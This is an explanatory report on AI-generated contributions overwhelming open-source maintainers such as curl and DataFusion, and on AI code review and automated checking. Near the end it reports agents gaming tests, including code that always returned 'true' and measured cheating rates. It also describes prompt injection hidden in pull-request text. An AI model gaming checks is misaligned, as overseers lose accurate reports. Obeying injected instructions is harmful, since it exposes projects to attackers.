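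They also moved the automatic tests of pull requests off the computing capacity that the Apache Software Foundation shares among its projects. On some days in the autumn, those tests had taken more than seven hours to start. The tests now run in the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the project, and use the contributor's own GitHub allowance. The project's wait fell to minutes.

This last change worked because it needed no judgement. The limit on open pull requests is harder to assess, partly because Lamb doesn't estimate how many would have arrived without it. The limit applies to each person, so 200 people with three pull requests each can still leave 600 open. When the number of new accounts triples, the total still grows, though more slowly than it would without the limit. On 1 December, Lamb reported that the number of open pull requests was still rising and didn't expect that to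 change.

Reviews also got stricter. Lamb now asks for changes on pull requests that other people have already approved, partly because some maintainers seem to rely on an AI reviewer's judgment when approving code. After several rounds of review, one pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, which made its effect on the program's behaviour much clearer. Different authors had also sent a series of patches for unusual database queries. Each patch handled its own query but introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution.

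The patches show why it isn't enough for each change to pass its own tests. Someone who knew the whole query planner could see that the project needed a new design, but a contributor working on one query probably couldn't. Lamb says AI-written code often solves the wrong problem, solves one that nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves its cause, but that human-written pull requests commonly have the same faults.

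The plan Lamb published in October gives priority to pull requests that another contributor has approved or that come from users of the software, earlier contributors, or GitHub accounts more than a year old with some history. Users know which changes would be useful and have a reason to keep working on a change until it is right. The plan makes it harder for newcomers to contribute, because they need a track record to get a review and reviews to build a track record. Lamb admits this and trusts that motivated people will find a way.

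If many projects do the same, open source will train fewer engineers. Lamb argues that this matters less than it used to, because people can learn a language or a framework faster from an AI tool than from an overworked maintainer. That may be right for a framework, but it is less convincing for learning to judge whether a change fits a large system.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

The best-documented case of a project under pressure is curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about the project nearly every week. The trouble began with security reports, which people can send without writing any code.

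From 2019, curl had a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. AI made it easy to write false reports that looked professional. Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, include one in which the function at fault didn't exist and the crash and debugging session were invented. Somebody still had to spend time finding this out.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans did little, because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

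The number of reports fell at first, though Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 warned that it was too early to draw conclusions. The project had moved its reports from HackerOne, a site that manages bug bounties, to GitHub at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. It moved back to HackerOne later that month, and Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the original move a mistake.

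In October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the false reports had been practically gone since the spring. Ending the payments may have removed the reason to send them, but AI tools also got much better at finding real flaws over the same months, so the same people might have started sending accurate reports even if curl had kept paying. The total number of reports then rose far above its old level without any payment, so money clearly isn't the reason for most of them now.

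In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise over the previous month in pull requests to curl made with AI. The quality varied, and many authors pasted long AI-written explanations instead of writing to the maintainers themselves. Stenberg suspected that some of them didn't understand the changes they had submitted. The project cut the number of pull requests a contributor can have open to two, whether or not they use AI.

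### Rules for contributors

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, read the AI policies of popular projects to check whether open source is turning against AI, as press coverage of cases like these can suggest. They searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found policies in 245 of them, then added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. The table gives the share of these 281 policies that contain each rule.

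| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Allow or encourage AI-written code | 83.3% |
| Require a person to review, understand or test it | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Hold the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI-written code | 14.9% |

The most common policy therefore lets contributors use AI if they take responsibility for the result. An earlier version of the study, with 118 policies, found 78% of them permissive, so there is no sign of a move towards bans. But the researchers found policies in only about one in eight of the 2,000 popular projects. Of 92 files that contain only an AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and projects had already revised half of the 92.

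Whether a project allows AI is a poor guide to how it treats weak pull requests. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against slop in the policies. Of these, 48.4% involved closing pull requests aggressively, 20.8% banning or blocking users, and 13.8% refusing fully autonomous agents. Other projects restrict new contributors or publicly name offenders. The Rust compiler team lets reviewers reject a burdensome pull request outright. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source projects, has gone further than most by banning AI-generated contributions in its terms of service.

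Projects differ even on how to disclose AI use. Some want a line naming the tool in each AI-assisted commit, while others forbid the co-author line that several agents add by default. A contributor who follows one project's rules may break another's. The inconsistency also makes AI's share of open-source code harder to measure, since researchers rely on these lines to find it.

A disclosure rule works only if people are honest. In Raskin and colleagues' data, 14% of the pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop included an admission of AI use. Many of the rest may have gone to projects that didn't ask. But curl did ask, and people submitting reports soon learned to deny using AI. Disclosure rules probably do most for careful contributors, who were never the main problem, by helping maintainers decide how closely to read their work.

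GitHub has also given maintainers more control. In February, it began letting them turn pull requests off entirely or accept them only from people with write access, as GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes. The second option lets a project keep its code public without taking pull requests from strangers. In June, GitHub added the limit on open pull requests that DataFusion and curl use, described in its *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). A maintainer sets the maximum and can exempt trusted contributors. By the end of that month, Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reported that maintainers could also stop outsiders from creating issues.

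The exemption list is a simple form of vouching by someone the project already trusts. It takes work to maintain, and GitHub plans to automate part of it by exempting people based on signals such as an earlier merged pull request or the age of their account. Lamb's ranking uses nearly the same signals. They are easy to check, but reviewers inside companies have found that a contributor's good record is a poor guide when an agent wrote the code.

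The evidence that these controls work is thin. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who like the limit. One says it has made people want to review again, which matters because volunteer reviewers can leave. But GitHub chose the quotes and published no measurements. It also concedes that a limit in one project doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, and it is exploring controls that would work across projects.

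Raskin and colleagues counted 342 pull requests opened in May 2026 that maintainers labelled as slop, 327 in June and 335 in July, so there was no clear fall after GitHub introduced the limit in mid-June. However, GitHub's total activity was accelerating over the same months, so a flat count might be an improvement. We also don't know how many of the projects had switched the limit on.

### What maintainers accept and reject

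Maintainers merge most agent-written pull requests that get a review. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 such pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, in projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 69.3% of them. The merge rate ranged from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for Codex and depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Type of change | Share merged |
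|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Reorganising existing code | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Making the program faster | 55.4% |

Agents did best where a mistake is easy to spot or does little harm. Maintainers may also check documentation less strictly than code, so the differences may not reflect only how good the agents were.

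The 69.3% isn't the chance that a stranger's AI-written pull request gets merged. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests that had at least one review or comment from someone other than the author, which left about a fifth of the original 33,596. This removed pull requests that maintainers closed without a word and those still waiting in a queue, both of which probably include a lot of slop. It also removed the ones that authors merged without any discussion. The figures don't separate maintainers who use an agent on their own project from outsiders, and there is no comparison with human pull requests. (Popescu and colleagues did make that comparison, and found that the answer differed by tool.)

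Outside contributors seem to be having less success getting their code merged. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the number of pull requests rose in 2025 and the share merged fell. The share fell more for one-time contributors than for others.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, either with a label or by changing the title. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 from July 2024 to July 2026, including more than 300 a month in the last three months. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total.

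The search could find only maintainers who used the word "slop", so it doesn't show that fewer than 1% of projects have a slop problem. It missed anyone who closed a bad pull request without labelling it or never opened it. Use of the label rose rapidly, probably mostly because slop increased, but some of the rise may reflect the word becoming popular.

Half of the labelled pull requests changed 37 lines or fewer, and most were closed within three days. They came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had only one labelled pull request in the data, so a small group of spammers can't have sent most of them. This also limits what bans and caps can do, because banning someone after their first bad pull request doesn't help much if they weren't going to send a second.

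The maintainers usually gave no reason for the label or for closing the pull request. When they did, the reasons ranged from code that didn't build to a feeling that the text looked like AI. Giving no reason saves maintainers time, and it seems fair if the author spent none on the work. But someone who wrote the code themselves and got the label by mistake wouldn't know what to change. Maintainers who judge by style will sometimes reject good work, and nobody has measured how often.

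### When the reports are correct

The experience of curl since the spring suggests that better AI has not eased this problem as it was supposed to, by sparing maintainers the work of sorting good contributions from bad ones. In a post that Willison quoted in *26th May 2026* (2026), Stenberg said that security reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024 and twice as fast as in 2025, and that their quality was higher than ever. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, he reported that the project had received 18 reports in 24 hours that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. In October there was a stretch with about ten a day.

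A false report can waste an afternoon, but an accurate one often takes longer. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days, because the team has to understand the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. Several people often run similar tools on the same code, so the team also gets duplicates. AI has made one step easier, since reports now usually include a working demonstration of the fault, but they run to hundreds of lines and often misjudge how serious the problem is.

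Maintainers can't just ignore these reports. Stenberg argues that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed, and some of the developers owe their support customers secure software.

The project's latest response, in force since 26 October, is to have people report flaws of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg calls this a survival measure and says all the key maintainers are overloaded. Security teams normally keep flaws secret until a fix is ready, because attackers can read public reports too. The project accepts that risk for minor flaws, which made up over 90% of recent submissions, to get more helpers.

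In November, curl joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for security flaws. The first email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what the team found when it went through them.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

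The wrong one recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw it warned about. Of the 45, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, which is excellent accuracy by the usual standard, but most were theoretical problems that no user had run into. Some came with an almost correct patch, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still pending, and the team hadn't started on another 23 ordinary bugs from the same delivery. Stenberg wrote that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

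AI tools now find flaws in curl faster than its experienced security team can deal with them. Curl is a well-run project, so others probably fare worse. For maintainers in this position, the shortage of competent engineers matters more than the quality of AI output, because even a correct report needs someone who knows the code to deal with it.

AI can also help with that work when skilled people stay involved. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, examined curl with AI tools for about a year. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in the project, and Stenberg (2026) reports only good experiences with them in *A curl audit by Aisle*. Aisle's staff also wrote several dozen commits for curl, so the maintainers got help with the repairs too.

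## Can AI reviewers and automated tests take over the checking?

If software could judge code as reliably as a good engineer, the shortage of engineers would matter much less. Software already checks code through automated tests and AI reviewers. AI reviewers can read and comment on any proposed change, but some of their comments are wrong. Tests are more dependable, but someone has to specify the correct result in advance, and often nobody has.

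### What AI reviewers contribute

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Reviewers on GitHub can attach a ready-made edit to a comment. In these projects, 56.5% of the edits suggested by people ended up in the merged code, compared with 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers.

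But AI reviewers suggested more than three times as many edits. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Who suggested the edit | Edits suggested | Share adopted | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25,673 | 56.5% | about 14,500 | about 11,200 |
| AI reviewers | 88,011 | 16.6% | about 14,600 | about 73,400 |

AI reviewers supplied about as many useful edits as human reviewers did, but for each useful edit they also suggested five that the author didn't adopt. Authors who can't tell which edits to accept get much less out of the tool.

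The 16.6% understates how often the AI reviewers found a real problem. The researchers read 383 rejected suggestions that someone had replied to. In 28.7%, the suggested code was wrong, but in 24.0% the author fixed the problem another way, so the reviewer was probably right that a problem existed. However, at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply, and we don't know why authors ignored those comments.

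AI reviewers also commented on a narrower range of issues. More than 95% of their comments were about defects or improvements to the code. People also asked questions, such as why the author was removing something, and pointed authors to the project's own conventions. Authors adopted 75.8% of the edits that shared this kind of knowledge, the highest rate of any type, but AI reviewers hardly ever suggested them. In 2025, AI reviewers therefore helped much more in checking that a change was correct than in checking that it fitted the system.

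Newer tools are better, but reviewers still report problems. In Newman and colleagues' summer 2026 survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was too shallow after relying on AI. One interviewee described AI comments that looked reasonable but made no sense, so code authors followed them and introduced new problems.

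### Faster decisions

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by the same four researchers, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026. It compared each project's reviews before the project used AI reviewers, after it adopted simple ones, and after it adopted agents that can look up the rest of the code and run tools.

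The study found that most projects reached decisions on pull requests faster, measured in days from opening to decision per thousand lines changed. This fell by 2.5 days from 8.5 in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and by 4.5 days from 10.4 in projects that moved quickly to agents. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier, simpler AI reviewers saw no significant change.

The number of days per thousand lines can fall without anyone deciding sooner. A 100-line pull request that waits one day counts as 10 days per thousand lines, and a 200-line one that waits one day counts as 5. Agents tended to be involved in reviews of larger changes, so some of the gain may be due to the size of the changes.

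The finding that quality didn't improve is weaker than it sounds. The researchers looked for six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a pull request that nobody reviewed. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of the reviews by people alone, and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. But most of the gap came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, and a bot that reads every pull request triggers it automatically. The researchers didn't count the bugs that got through, so the study doesn't show whether AI reviewers let more bugs through.

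The human responses in these reviews are more worrying. In most reviews that an agent started or several agents joined, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix. That reviewer would probably not have noticed if the agent's summary had been wrong.

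### How often people look at agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who reviewed the 33,596 agent pull requests from which Pinna and colleagues drew their merge rates. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI, and 16% had some participation by a person. The count misses maintainers who read the code and approved it without a comment, so people must have looked at more than 16%.

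People review agents' code about as rarely as they review human code. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones (counting unreviewed pull requests in both totals). AI alone reviewed 41% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones.

About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's own pull requests. Giving these instructions can be a good use of a reviewer's time, but it isn't an independent judgement of the result, and it can take a lot of effort. In their study of review conversations, Zhong and colleagues describe a 16-turn exchange in which an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request and then replied that it couldn't create one.

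### The case for dropping human review

Monperrus (2026) makes the fullest argument for AI taking over code review, in *The End of Code Review*. Monperrus holds that people were never very good at finding deep faults by reading code, and cites earlier research at Microsoft in which reviews mostly improved maintainability and spread knowledge. In Monperrus's view, agents can now find faults, enforce a project's style and explain changes to the team on every commit.

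Monperrus also argues that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose mistakes are hard to see, so a reviewer approves them because they look right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents improve. Monperrus would have a different agent review each change, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that regulators care about.

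The worry that reviewers will approve code without really checking it has good support. At the company He and colleagues studied, silent approvals roughly doubled as the amount of code grew. But at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers asked for changes about twice as often after the firms adopted AI agents, so human review doesn't always become a formality.

The evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, and the best agents fix more than 80% of them. SWE-bench uses the projects' tests to decide whether a fix works, so a high score shows that agents can write code that passes those tests. That is a different skill from judging a change when tests can't determine whether it is good.

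StrongDM, the security software firm that forbids human review, has put the argument into practice. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the firm's chief technology officer, suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI. At 21 working days a month, that is roughly 25 times what the company in He and colleagues' study spent on Claude Code per developer. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so the example shows that a team can work this way but not how good the software is.

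### The case for keeping it

OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security, takes the opposite position in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It tells developers not to deploy AI code that no person has reviewed and approved, and not to treat an AI's approval as a substitute. It also says every change needs a human owner responsible for it. According to Newman and colleagues, the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, also require human review, for reasons of security and responsibility.

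One reason for such rules is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss only 4% (20% of 20%) if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the agent was reviewing its own work in 94% of the conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code.

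Monperrus proposes using several agents built on different models and requiring all of them to approve. That should help, but it would also block more good changes. If each of two agents wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will object to 19%. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated repeated passes and multiple agents among the most useful ways to get better AI reviews, though some found that the agents kept catching the same issues.

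Using different models doesn't remove the risk of manipulation. OWASP warns of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a pull request's description or comments and an agent that reads them may follow them. An AI reviewer with the power to approve changes would be an obvious target, especially in open-source projects that accept pull requests from strangers. Defra, the UK's environment department, tells its developers that this weakness can't be fully fixed, and wants a person's approval before a model can cause code to be merged.

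Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for software and that regulators aren't prepared for this. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies between December 2024 and November 2025. Some expected firms to need human review to protect themselves from lawsuits, and 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years, while 23% expected to spend less.

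For code from strangers, I find the security argument the strongest of these. Inside companies, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes. They mostly disagree about whether a company can tell which changes are risky before a person reads them, given that a risky change can look routine, as did the fix that would have broken how people view their email.

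### What happened when Meta automated approval

Meta has tried to do this sorting at a very large scale. Over one year, the typical merged change roughly doubled in length, the number of changes per developer rose 51%, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR.

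RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and approves the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or more. Changes that fail any of these steps go to a person. Some purely mechanical edits skip the AI reviewer because engineers have already approved the program that makes them. Meta also stops its AI editing tool from merging certain changes to tests without a person, which makes sense if tests help keep the system safe.

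RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them by the time of the May 2026 paper. These changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

But RADAR handles only the safest changes, so we would expect them to do better even if the AI reviewer were useless. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 40% would be spread among the other 90% of changes, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. A stricter cutoff would widen the gap. Much of the fiftyfold difference could therefore come from sorting changes by risk.

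Sorting changes by risk is useful. Meta's experts also examined the incidents, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means a person wouldn't have caught them either. This is good evidence that a company can stop reading changes it has reliably identified as low-risk, such as the removal of unused code. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could judge the changes Meta still sends to people.

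RADAR approved about 60% of the changes that qualified for it. If a company could safely approve 60% of *all* its changes automatically, its volume could grow 2.5 times before people had more changes to review than at the start. GitHub's commits grew 2.7 times in one year. At that rate, the company's reviewers would have more changes to review than at the start within a year, and those changes would be the hardest ones.

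Even less outcome data supports human review. Human review became rarer at the company He and colleagues studied, but the share of changes reverted didn't rise. Chen and Stratton found that review took up more labour at the firms they studied, where bug reports didn't rise either. The firms in the two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. A company could learn much more by sending a random sample of AI-approved changes to human reviewers and counting the serious faults they find. Meta already merges some changes before a human reviews them, so it is well placed to try this.

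### When the right answer already exists

Automated checking has been most impressive in rewrites of existing programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Claude moved it in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take about 134 working days, so one engineer couldn't have checked it line by line.

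*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support and estimated the AI cost at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Such estimates often overstate the time AI saves, but even a much smaller saving would be large.

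Rewrites suit agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. If the online shop moves its checkout to another programming language, an agent can run 100,000 past orders through both versions and compare the totals. Where they differ, the agent can look for the cause, change the code and rerun the comparison without asking anyone. A good set of existing tests can do the same job if it checks the program from the outside, because such tests work whichever language the program uses.

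A new feature has no old version to copy. If the shop starts accepting foreign postcodes, somebody has to decide whether an Irish one without a space is valid. If the agent decides, its tests will probably pass even if the decision is wrong. Most development work changes what software does, so the rewrites are a poor guide to how much checking machines can take over in general.

Comparing a rewritten program's output with the original's covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and it treats the old program's bugs as correct. It also can't show whether people will find the new code easy to change. An engineer who knew the old version well may be close to a novice in the new one, so even a rewrite that works perfectly can leave a team with fewer people competent to judge the next change.

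StrongDM has tried to create a standard for software that doesn't exist yet. Its first agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote descriptions of what a user should be able to do, which McCarthy calls scenarios. It often stored them outside the codebase so that the coding agents couldn't rewrite them to suit the code. An AI then judges what share of attempts would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services its software depends on, such as Slack and Jira, so that agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

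The team can check its copies of Slack and Jira against the real services, but it has no such standard for the scenarios. Whoever writes them has to know what users need and what could go wrong, and a missing scenario can let through the same fault as a careless review. StrongDM still needs competent engineers, but they spend their time specifying what the software should do instead of reading code.

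Automated standards also work only if agents try to meet them honestly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, tested agents in 25 scenarios. The share of runs in which they cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an agent cheats in most runs, a passing test is weak evidence that its code works, unless the agent could not see or change the test.
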